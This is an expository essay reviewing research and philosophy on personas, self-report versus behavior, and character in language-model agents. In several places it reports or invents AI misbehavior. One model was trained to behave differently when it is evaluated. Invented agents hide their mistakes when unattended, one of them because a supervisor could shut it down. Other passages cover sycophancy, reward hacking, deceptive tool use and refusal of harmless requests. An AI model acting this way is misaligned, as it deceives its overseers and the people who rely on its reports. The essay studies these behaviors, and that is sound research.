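Two studies appear to disagree about how much the persona a model plays affects its answers. The persona explained less than 4% of the variation in answers in one study and about 90% in the other.

*Measure what Matters*, by Alexandra Yost and colleagues, describes a study in which language models played police officers. Its main results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model. Experts wrote 20 situations that an officer might face, and a language model expanded them to 4,000 by varying features such as urgency, danger and ambiguity. Each situation offered six courses of action, one for each trait in the HEXACO personality model. The police personas were of eight types, such as "tough cop" and "nice cop".

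In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as someone with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model wrote an account of a workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also rated the accounts, without being told which persona had produced them.

| Source of variation | Police study | ADHD study, self-reports | ADHD study, observer ratings |
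|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.75% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Scenario | 38.9% | not varied | not varied |
| Model | not separated | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the persona prompt | not separated | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 57.3% | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The ADHD study had only one writing task, so situations could not explain any of the variation in its results. Its personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and the questionnaire measured the same kind of symptoms that the prompts described. In the police study, by contrast, the scenarios ranged from paperwork to life-threatening emergencies, while the personas all had the same job.

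A share of variance depends on what researchers include in the sample. Observers in the ADHD study gave the low, moderate and high personas average scores of 0.35, 15.6 and 20.0 out of 36. If Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had used only the moderate and high personas, the persona's share would have been about 31%, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. Adding a con artist and a monk to a police study would probably have increased the share for personas.

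In the ADHD study, the person explains about 90% of the variation if we count the persona as the person, but under 3% if we count the model's weights as the person. The prompts told most of the models how to behave, so the low figure doesn't mean that models are all alike.

The 57% of variation left over in the police study mixes noise with the interaction between persona and scenario. For each pairing of persona and scenario, Yost and colleagues recorded the model's most frequent choice out of five attempts. They argue that the leftover variation is not just noise, because only 5.3% of pairings ended in a tie. This is weak evidence, since a model that switches between two options cannot tie in five attempts. The researchers could have estimated the noise directly from how much the five choices varied, and used that to estimate the interaction.

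The way they seem to have calculated the shares is also a problem. They numbered the six choices in alphabetical order, from 0 for agreeableness to 5 for openness. The published frequencies of the choices give a variance of about 2.37 on this scale, close to the reported total of 2.40, which suggests that the shares come from these numbers. If so, listing the traits in a different order would have changed the shares.

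### What a fixed persona leaves out

Tamunotonye Harry and Yuanyuan Feng of the University of Vermont consider a related problem in *Personas Are Not People*. Companies and researchers increasingly test surveys and advertisements on simulated people, each of whom is a language model with a written persona. Harry and Feng ask whether such a population can respond to new situations as real people do. They write behavior as

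behavior = f(stable attributes, active identity, situation) + noise

Here, an identity is a role with its own norms, such as parent, employee or friend, and the situation determines which role is active. In a simulation, f is the language model.

Harry and Feng then split the person-by-situation interaction into a part typical of a kind of person and a part specific to the individual. For example, people who distrust institutions may tend to react alike to a hospital's advertisement. They argue that no fixed persona can reproduce the individual part. A simulated response depends only on the persona, the situation and the randomness in the model's output. If none of these contains information about an individual's specific responses, the simulation cannot correlate with them, however large the model or detailed the persona.

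The proof rests on two main assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

- Whoever writes the persona knows nothing about the individual's specific responses beyond what their type and demographics imply.
- The situations in which people appear reveal nothing about those responses either.

The proof depends mostly on its first assumption. A persona can be fixed and still describe an if-then profile, such as "gets angry when criticized but stays calm when teased". Harry and Feng accept that a persona based on someone's own responses in several contexts would break the assumption, so the proof applies only to personas that leave the profile out. Their alternative design stores a set of identities for each simulated person and activates one to suit the situation. But that set is also fixed, so the design can do better only if the stored information includes something about how that particular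 person responds.

When the assumptions hold only approximately, Harry and Feng show that the covariance between simulated and real specific responses is at most 4M²√(ε/2), where M is the largest size either response can have and ε measures how much information the persona and the situation leak. The covariance can never exceed M², so this limit is uninformative once ε reaches 0.125, less than a fifth of the information in a coin toss.

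Harry and Feng tested three designs on posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, each from a different forum. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the users, and the table shows the results averaged over the Big Five traits.

| Design | Share of variation between people | Correlation with individuals' specific responses |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1% | |
| Fixed persona | 91% | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona, with the context named | 80% | 0.025 |
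| Identity chosen to suit the context | 29% | 0.004 |

The fixed personas were far too consistent, a serious problem for anyone using them to stand in for people. The alternative came closer on average, but its accuracy varied widely by trait. It was almost exactly right for extraversion, but for agreeableness, differences between people accounted for 57% of the variation, compared with about 1% in reality. No design captured individuals' specific responses. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it does not show whether the alternative is any better at capturing those responses.

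The 1% comes from an analysis of the language in three posts per person, each written for a different forum, so it should not be taken as a general estimate of how much people differ. Fleeson, who found that people's average behavior is very stable from week to week, used far more observations of each person.

The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about clinical trial advertisements. The survey found that trust in the healthcare system changed how people reacted to one theme, blood pressure. Harry and Feng checked whether simulations reproduced the direction of six such effects. The fixed personas matched five, but none after the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme. The alternative matched two, fewer than the average of three expected from guessing. If one sentence can reverse the pattern, a match may reflect the wording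 more than the people being simulated.

The proof sets no limit on the if-then profile of an agent that simulates nobody. An agent that processes a company's invoices, for example, has no human counterpart whose responses it could fail to reproduce. The same reasoning gives some grounds to expect a stable profile. If the weights and prompt are fixed and the agent has no memory, only the situation and chance can change what it does, so its average response should be the same whenever exactly the same situation recurs. That would not make the response distinctive, because every agent might respond the same way.

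### Human situations and models

Situations need a definition too. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) identifies five main taxonomies of the psychological features that people see in situations. One is DIAMONDS, which Kuper and colleagues used in their studies of contingencies. It measures how strongly a situation involves duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. These measurements correlate with observable features of the situation and with what people do in it.

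*Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) proposes that software should use such ratings to understand its users' situations, which is a sensible use of a human taxonomy. *HEART-Bench* (2026) uses DIAMONDS to design situations for the models themselves, to test whether their decisions fit a persona. Two psychology researchers rated 64 scenarios on all eight dimensions from 1 to 7, and reconsidered any ratings that differed by more than a point.

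Careful ratings of this kind show how people see a situation, but not whether the same features affect how models behave. If deception does, a model's behavior in one situation that involves deception should predict its behavior in another such situation better than it predicts its behavior in situations without deception.

Some of the eight dimensions look unpromising for agents. Mating will seldom come up in a coding task, and Duty is high in nearly every run, so it cannot explain much variation. A taxonomy based on human experience would also probably omit the amount of irrelevant filler in a prompt, which affected some models in the AISI experiments.

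A model's internal activity could help researchers find the categories of situation that matter for that model. Wei and colleagues found that activity clustered by topic, but they had chosen the topics in advance. Zhang and colleagues likewise drew their situations from a collection based on the Riverside Situational Q-Sort, a tool for describing the situations people encounter. Neither study could have found a kind of situation that matters only for models.

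### When an agent recognizes a test

An agent's behavior can depend on whether it takes its situation to be a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a version of Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. The trained model added them when researchers told it that it was being evaluated and when it could infer this from context. Because the researchers deliberately created this pattern, the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to monitor models' internal activity for signs of evaluation awareness during its pre-release audits.

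In Mischel and Shoda's terms, being tested is a psychological situation, because it depends on whether the agent believes the run is a test. The agent may mistake real work for a test, or the reverse.

Suppose agent A reports 95% of its mistakes when it recognizes a test and 60% otherwise, while agent B reports 85% and 80%. If both agents recognize every test, A will look more honest even though B is more honest at work. More tests of the same kind would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

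Hartshorne and May avoided this problem by hiding their tests in schoolwork and games. Researchers who test agents have to do the same, but a scenario that seems natural to them may still contain cues that a model has learned to associate with tests.

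## Whether self-descriptions and chat behavior predict what agents do

The easiest way to find out how an agent will act is to ask it, and the next easiest is to chat with it or give it written dilemmas. Watching it work takes longer, and its mistakes may do real damage. Developers would therefore like to predict actions from words, as employers do when they rely on questionnaires and interviews. But each step from self-description to chat to work also changes the situation, and the trait, situation and if-then views differ on what should carry over. A trait should show up at every step. If situations control behavior, a questionnaire mostly shows how a model answers questionnaires. On the if-then view, an answer about one kind of situation may predict behavior only in that kind of situation.

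### Coherent answers, unrelated behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning how well someone controls impulses and keeps to goals. They compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterward, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation, and correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models rated their self-regulation higher when they rated themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic.

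The researchers then gave 12 assistants four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, reads that the user disagrees, and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and later rates its confidence again.
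- **Implicit bias:** The model pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of two social groups.

Research on people suggests which way each trait should push each behavior. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, though that is more than the 5% or so expected if the self-reports had no connection to behavior. Of the significant links, 52% ran in the expected direction, about what chance would give. So there may have been some connection, but nobody could have used it for prediction without first observing the behavior. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. None of the other models was clearly better than chance.

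Personas widened the gap between how models described themselves and how they behaved. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, their self-rated agreeableness rose sharply. Each extra standard deviation in that rating multiplied the odds that a model had been given the persona by about 40 to 80, compared with at most 1.4 for sycophancy. A persona of strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on the card game.

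A trait theorist could object that broad traits predict single behaviors poorly in people too. The models also answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations, so they could not see their earlier answers. Some of the same researchers addressed both points in a second study.

### Asking about one behavior at a time

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. This theory, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, explains an action by the person's intention to perform it. The intention depends on the person's attitude toward the action, the social pressure they feel (the subjective norm), and how far they believe they can carry it out (perceived behavioral control). Questions based on the theory specify the action, its target, the context and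 the time. A Big Five question is about whether you are a cautious person, while one of these is about whether you intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual limit for broad traits at about 0.20.

The researchers tested 11 models on the same four tasks. Each task had two contrasting policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain, and each questionnaire asked about one of the two policies. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For each model, they correlated its rating of a policy with how closely it followed that policy. The prompts did not instruct the model to act as it had said it would.

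When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range found in people. The most predictive Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a model's behavior, three were statistically significant, and about four would be expected by chance.

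The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, and the task mentioned neither policy. They also repeated the test with personas. The table shows the correlation between models' answers and their behavior, using the question type that predicted behavior best. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one kind of conversation matched its behavior in the other, without personas.

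| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Match in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

The raw rates show why the link disappeared for sycophancy. The models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgment, but they gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. Three models, from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, changed almost completely. An auditor who asked them about their independence and then tested it in the same conversation would have found hardly any sycophancy, although they gave in to most users who had not asked.

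Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the link between self-description and behavior persists when something outside the prompt fixes the behavior, as training seems to do for implicit bias. This fits the extremes in the table. But risk-taking was about as repeatable as honesty, and models' intentions hardly predicted it in separate conversations. A model can therefore behave the same way every time and still misdescribe what it does.

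The researchers compare the negative correlation for implicit bias to a pattern sometimes seen in people, whose efforts to suppress a bias can strengthen it. A simpler explanation is that most models approve of unbiased sorting but also make stereotyped pairings, so they give the higher rating to the policy they follow less. If suppression were backfiring, the models that approved most strongly of unbiased sorting should have been the most biased, but approval and bias were essentially unrelated across models.

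The averages also hide large differences between models. The average correlation of 0.53 for honesty comes mostly from three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others had correlations of 0.15 or less. Over all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The reliability of self-descriptions therefore has to be checked for each model and each behavior.

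The 30 personas were short descriptions, such as "a former Olympic discus thrower", and they made the models' answers more consistent across conversations. The correlation between stated intentions in one conversation and another rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for self-rated openness it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But no model gained a link between words and behavior, and the link weakened in the two models that already had one. This is not very surprising, since being a discus thrower implies nothing about whether to defer to other people. The agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* is a fairer test because it described the trait being measured, but it didn't make behavior match self-descriptions either.

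The 0.01 for openness also weakens the case against the Big Five. It means that a model that rated itself unusually open in one conversation was no more likely than usual to do so in another with the same settings. Such variation is noise, so it cannot predict behavior in a new conversation. Trait theorists also do not care much about one model's fluctuations around its own average. They want to know whether, for example, models that describe themselves as more neurotic are more cautious than other models. Kocielnik and colleagues could barely test this with only 11 models, but those that rated themselves more neurotic did turn over fewer cards. Openness was linked to implicit bias, but in the opposite direction from the one expected.

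### Priming or an if-then profile

The advantage of narrow questions over broad ones seems to favor if-then descriptions, because an intention to defer when uncertain is already a small if-then rule. But when the question and the task are in the same conversation, the question also influences the model's behavior, an effect psychologists call priming. A model that has just rated a policy still has that policy in its context and tends to follow it. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions none of the tasks, had a priming effect. After filling it in, models gave in to the user 17% of the time instead of 55%, and turned over about 13 cards instead of 9.

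Having just answered a questionnaire is therefore a situation. Its influence is a situation effect if all models respond alike, and part of an if-then profile if they respond differently. After the questions about independence, the models responded alike, with sycophancy scores at or near zero in 99.7% of cases. This is a strong situation, like a red light. After the questions about deferring, scores ranged from never giving in to always giving in, and differences between models accounted for 57% of the variation.

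Those differences could come from stable profiles. Some models may treat any mention of deference as permission to give in, while others ignore it. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the same models give in across new dilemmas and different hints. Until then, it is safer to describe most of the link between words and behavior in a shared conversation as priming.

### From general statements to concrete advice

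A questionnaire might fail to predict behavior because its questions are too remote from it. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, turned questionnaire statements into tests that were closer to the behavior. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them as advice. For instance, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person do so. A language model then wrote 16 situational judgment tests for each statement. In each test, a user describes a dilemma and two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every test, and 2,357 tests remained.

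In one test, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this case preferred to wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

The researchers sampled 20 free-form answers to each test from 25 models, and another model recorded which action each answer recommended. They also asked the models how far they agreed with the reworded statements. They compared the two sets of responses only on dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may give a plainly expected answer regardless of its own tendency.

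All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of the rating scale isn't equivalent to recommending the impulsive action half the time, and the wording of the dilemmas may have made acting at once sound attractive. Comparing how the models rank on each measure gives better evidence, because wording that affects every model equally wouldn't change the rankings. By that comparison, the models' self-ratings still often failed to predict which of them would show more of a trait in their advice.

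Trait theorists cannot blame this failure on single acts, because both the ratings and the choices were averages over many items. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain it well either, because a model usually recommended the same action in more than 90% of its 20 answers to a dilemma, even when people were evenly divided. The models thus had high temporal stability within each dilemma, as the if-then view requires. But the study doesn't show whether a model that favored speed in one dilemma about money would favor it in the next, so these stable choices are not yet a profile. Like the propensity scores and police scenarios described earlier, the tests also cover only what models say, so they don't show whether a model that recommends a trip would book it.

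### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for people may also fail to predict models' behavior because models may differ in ways these questionnaires don't ask about, such as how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about such habits and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. Statistical analysis grouped the answers into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. For comparison, 151 people rated samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests.

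A trait theorist should want to compare self-descriptions with human ratings across individual models, and here the self-descriptions predicted the ratings poorly. The correlation averaged 0.09 over the five factors. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The models that called themselves wordy did not clearly write longer answers.

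Noisy ratings cannot fully explain why self-descriptions failed. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, and they were most reliable for guardedness, where self-description failed completely. So models do seem to differ in lasting ways in how guarded they are, at least in chat, and a trait score based on observation could record these differences. A trait theorist can therefore stop using questionnaires for language models and still hold that the models have traits.

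Contreras also found that the models ranked differently on two kinds of item within the questionnaire. Some items asked directly about a tendency, and others described a scenario with four options. Models that scored high on the direct items for a tendency were no more likely than others to score high on the scenarios for it.

### Trained characters in chat and in agent work

A model's behavior in chat might predict what it does as an agent better than its self-descriptions do. Developers spend much of their effort on training a character into a model, and they mostly train and check it in chat. But agents work in a different format, with long instructions, lists of tools and the results of earlier commands.

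Maiya and colleagues published a method called open character training and the models they made with it. They gave each of three small open models 11 different characters, such as sarcastic, poetic, remorseful or loving. A stronger model first demonstrated how each character would respond, and the small model then trained on reflections it had written in character. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess which of the 11 characters wrote a piece of text.

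A replication in 2026 used ten of these characters and measured the classifier's success by macro-F1. To calculate this score, one first finds two numbers for each character. Precision is the share of texts labeled with a character that really came from it, and recall is the share of the character's own texts that the classifier labeled correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

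If the classifier labels 100 texts as sarcastic and 60 of those labels are correct, precision is 0.6. If the sarcastic model wrote 120 texts, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.55. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the characters, so the classifier cannot score well by recognizing only the easy ones. Guessing at random among 11 characters would score about 0.09.

In chat, the classifier's macro-F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the underlying model, which is close to what Maiya and colleagues had reported. The replication then tested the same trained models as agents. Each received a long system prompt and a set of tools, and made simulated tool calls until it sent an email. When the classifier read only the text of these emails, its macro-F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

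The drop may have occurred because the scaffold suppressed the character, or because people expect emails to sound more neutral than chat. A follow-up experiment removed the agent instructions from the system prompt and asked the models only to draft the email. The classifier then recognized the characters much more often, so most of the drop came from the scaffold and a smaller part from the email format. This also partly addresses the worry that a classifier trained on chat might be bad at reading emails of any kind.

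Most of the characters carried over to some extent, and even 0.29 is about three times the score for guessing. Before character training, the emails scored near chance. A trait theorist can cite what carried over, and a situationist can cite how much was lost when the scaffold changed. The drop was uneven, with some characters surviving much better than others. This is a person-by-situation interaction, if we count the trained character as the person. Anyone choosing between two characters based on a chat could therefore pick the one that disappears in agentic tasks.

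The models had only 4 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than those companies use for serious agent work. A small model that has trouble formatting its tool calls may have little capacity left to keep up a sarcastic tone. Most of the characters were also matters of style, and leaving a joke out of a business email is often good judgment. Finally, the experiment looked at the text of emails and did not examine whether an impulsive character deleted files sooner or a loving one took more care over other people's data.

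### Training for good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI focused on conduct rather than style. They described 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and a language model turned the descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while a comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

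On held-out conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers also ran 53 tests that others had designed or that used different formats, on topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Some of the tests involved agents. For example, the model used tools less deceptively, although the added training had not targeted good behavior with tools.

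In a narrower version of the experiment, the researchers restricted the added conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. On programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good behavior rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training in one narrow field improved conduct in unrelated ones, whereas training models to write insecure code had made it worse.

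Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gains. When they kept the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they tried, so the gains depended on what they rewarded. The trained model refused more often on the tests of good conduct, in 23.9% of cases compared with 13.2%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases in which neither model refused.

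It is harder to rule out that the model behaved better because it recognized the tests. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real conversations. Since the average over all 53 tests was 9.1, the average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5, about three times as large. The two sets also test different things, so recognition of tests is only one possible reason for the difference.

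These gains support the trait view in that a single cause can improve conduct in many situations at once, but they do not show that models keep the same rank order from one situation to another. OpenAI has separately scored its models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests of good conduct. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, slightly below the 0.14 that Newcomb found among boys at camp. This is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test still predicts its score on another poorly.

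Epstein's argument about averaging also applies here. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages over 50 such tests would correlate at about 0.86 with averages over another 50. But this correlation need not come from a shared trait. The models span several generations, and newer ones may do better on many tests because OpenAI improved its training in many separate ways.

The OpenAI results suggest more transfer from chat to agent work than the replication of character training does, but the OpenAI study scored conduct, while the replication tested whether a classifier could recognize a style. The studies also differed in model size and training method. Neither ranked several independently developed models on the same behavior in both settings, a comparison that someone choosing an agent based on a chat would need.

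Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training with system prompts. They told both models to act as a bad medical adviser and scored them on five tests about physical and mental health. The comparison model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. When the prompt instead described a careful adviser, both scores rose by about 0.09. The training had therefore made the model less responsive to a harmful prompt but no less responsive to a helpful one, so it changed how the model responds to different kinds of situations as well as its average conduct.

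## Whether a conditional pattern can be good character

An if-then pattern can be stable without being good. Suppose an agent consistently reports its mistakes when a person is following the run and hides them when nobody is, month after month and on every kind of task. Its if-then profile is perfectly stable, but the agent is no more honest than a person who tells friends the truth and lies to parents and teachers.

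The same is true of broad traits. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book, the philosopher John Doris gives the example of a Nazi who cannot be bribed to spare Jews. The man resists temptation and acts on his principles in every situation, so Doris grants that he arguably has integrity. His consistency makes him more dangerous. Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about what a pattern of behavior needs, beyond stability, to count as good character.

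### Harman and Doris against broad virtues

In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a lasting disposition to judge, feel and act well, even when that is hard. Doris calls such a trait robust. Someone who has it will show the relevant behavior with a probability markedly above chance across a wide variety of situations, including some that discourage it. The discouraging situations provide the best evidence of the trait, because being friendly at a party where everyone is friendly is weak evidence that a person is friendly in general.

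The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there was no evidence that people have character traits. As Kupperman notes in *Indispensability of Character* (2001), Harman required a character trait to be a broad disposition, so narrow habits did not count. Harman relied mainly on Milgram's obedience experiments. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris drew on a wider set of studies and concluded, in his own crude summary, that "people typically lack character".

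Their argument is about what made people behave well or badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so it applies even to conditions in which most people behaved well. In the original dime study, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not. Whether or not that result holds up, it illustrates the point. A dime is no reason to help someone, and a compassionate person's help should not depend on it. Most of Milgram's participants had the opposite fault, because they kept going despite screams that gave them an excellent reason to stop.

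This leaves local traits, such as reliably helping after finding a dime. Doris expects the same person to have local dispositions to both honesty and dishonesty, which he calls fragmentation. The agent that hides its mistakes when unattended is a simple case. He adds that we could learn quite a bit about how someone will behave from a reasonably complete inventory of their local traits. Such an inventory would be much like an if-then profile.

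Harman later softened his position in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009). He denies that social psychology has shown there are no character traits, and says only that it undermines our confidence that they obviously exist. Like the psychologists who used "trait" in two senses, he separates regularities in what someone actually does from dispositions that cover situations they have never faced.

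This difference matters for an agent that has only ever worked under supervision and has never been dishonest. The agent is honest if a trait is a regularity in actual conduct, but we can't tell from its record whether it is honest if a trait includes what it would do when left alone. Harman finds it more reasonable to believe in traits of the first kind, and would rather arrange institutions so that people don't end up in situations where they act badly. For AI agents, this means continuing to watch them. That is sound advice, but a company that wants to leave an agent running overnight needs to know how it would behave unsupervised.

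### Consistency from the inside

Rachana Kamtekar replied in 2004 that the experiments had tested a poor idea of character. On her account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation, and it requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what contributes to a good life. Virtuous people are consistent relative to their own values, goals and plans, so their behavior may make sense to them but look inconsistent to an observer. For example, an agent that writes two lines to an engineer and two pages to a beginner may be trying to be understood in both cases.

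However, the agent that hides its mistakes when unattended could also be pursuing a single aim, to look competent, and the incorruptible Nazi could have a single aim too. Good character therefore takes more than behavior that makes sense given the agent's own aims. Kamtekar's reply depends on her requirement of practical wisdom, which concerns whether those aims are good.

Doris had already objected to accounts that place virtue mainly in how a person sees a situation. He imagined an epitaph for a man whose ethical perceptions were always admirable but whose behavior was only average. Harman replied to Kamtekar that, whatever social psychologists mean by "character", the interesting question is whether the experiments cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about character or on some version of virtue ethics.

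Many defenders of virtue ethics accept that virtue is rare. Aristotle did too, writing that most people obey fear rather than shame and "avoid what is base because of the penalties". That fairly describes an agent that is candid only under supervision. If virtue is an ideal, low correlations among schoolchildren or language models are no objection to it, because they only show how far most of them fall short.

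### Building virtues out of if-then profiles

In *Virtue as Social Intelligence*, Nancy Snow uses Mischel and Shoda's theory to defend virtue. She argues that the experiments compared the wrong situations because they grouped situations by objective similarity rather than by what they meant to the person. Daniel Russell makes a similar argument, and West (2018) defends it against critics in *Virtue Ethics is Empirically Adequate*.

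According to *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, Alfano's review of Snow's and Russell's books, both count a stable pattern as a virtue only if it is admirable, responds to reasons and involves a special kind of intelligence. For Snow this is social intelligence, and for Russell it is practical wisdom.

Snow also explains how a narrow, local trait could grow into a virtue. Suppose a woman notices that she is generous when in a good mood and stingy when in a bad one. She asks why she gives when she does, and realizes that the reason applies whatever her mood. She then tries to see each situation as she would in a good mood, which could make her generous in bad moods too.

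Mischel and Shoda's theory helps less with this question than it first seems to. The agent that hides its mistakes may expect someone to check its work in some runs and not in others. If we group the runs by what the agent expects, its behavior is fully consistent, because it always reports its mistakes when it expects someone to find them. Defining situations by their meaning to the individual therefore makes bad patterns look as coherent as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Harman and Doris could accept much of the theory and still deny that most people have the traditional virtues.

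Whether a conditional pattern can be good character depends mainly on the requirement that a virtue respond to reasons. An agent should report a mistake because someone may otherwise rely on faulty work. That reason is just as strong when nobody is watching, but it is much weaker if the mistake is a misspelling in the agent's own notes. An honest agent's profile should therefore vary with the strength of the reason, but not with whether anyone is watching. The following invented figures show the percentage of mistakes that two agents report.

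| Invented example | Serious, supervised | Serious, unattended | Trivial, supervised | Trivial, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent D | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

Both agents average 57.5%, and the standard deviation of each agent's four rates is 37.5 points. If these are true long-run rates, the two profiles are also equally stable. But agent C usually speaks up when a mistake could hurt someone, while agent D usually speaks up when someone is there to notice.

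Even agent C's profile would not prove that it acts for the right reason. Hurka (2014) points out in *Virtuous Acts, Virtuous Dispositions* that we stop calling people generous when we learn that they gave only to impress bystanders. An agent that suspects that every run is a test might report serious mistakes at the same rate everywhere only because it never believes that it is unobserved.

Alfano also objects to Snow's view that a virtuous person's motives shape their perception, so that someone who wants to see the best in people will interpret their behavior more kindly. Changing one's beliefs whenever one's wishes change is irrational. An agent auditing expense claims with that attitude could miss a fraud. Good motives can reasonably direct an agent's attention, but its conclusions should depend on the evidence.

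In his book, Russell counts virtues by their characteristic reasons, which gives a way to decide how many virtues a set of narrow patterns represents. He treats one virtue as a special case of another when its reason implies the other's, as giving on a grand scale is a form of generosity. On this approach, admitting errors to a supervisor and admitting them to a customer would belong to the same virtue if the agent does both because other people depend on its work. If it admits errors to the supervisor only because the supervisor can shut it down, the two habits are largely unrelated, even if they look similar.

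### Mixed traits and limited virtues

Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, thinks most people have broad "mixed traits", which combine good dispositions with bad ones. A person with a mixed trait may help readily when feeling guilty or cheerful and hold back when afraid of embarrassment. Their behavior varies in a regular way, but often for reasons other than the other person's need. On Miller's account, many if-then profiles are therefore neither good enough to count as virtues nor bad enough to count as vices.

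The theory implies that people are mostly wrong when they call each other honest or cruel. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* disputes this, citing evidence that such judgments are more reliable than the theory implies.

A review of Miller's *Moral Character* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions his standard for compassion. Miller expects a compassionate person to help strangers when it is easy, such as by picking up papers they have dropped. The reviewer imagines Maria, who runs a homeless shelter because she cares about the people in it and is a devoted mother to two adopted boys. Even if Maria were poor at helping random strangers with small problems, the reviewer would still call her compassionate. Her sister Raquel is a mail carrier who volunteers at the shelter every other weekend and looks after her family and friends. Raquel might count as a compassionate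 mother, sister and friend without being a compassionate person in general.

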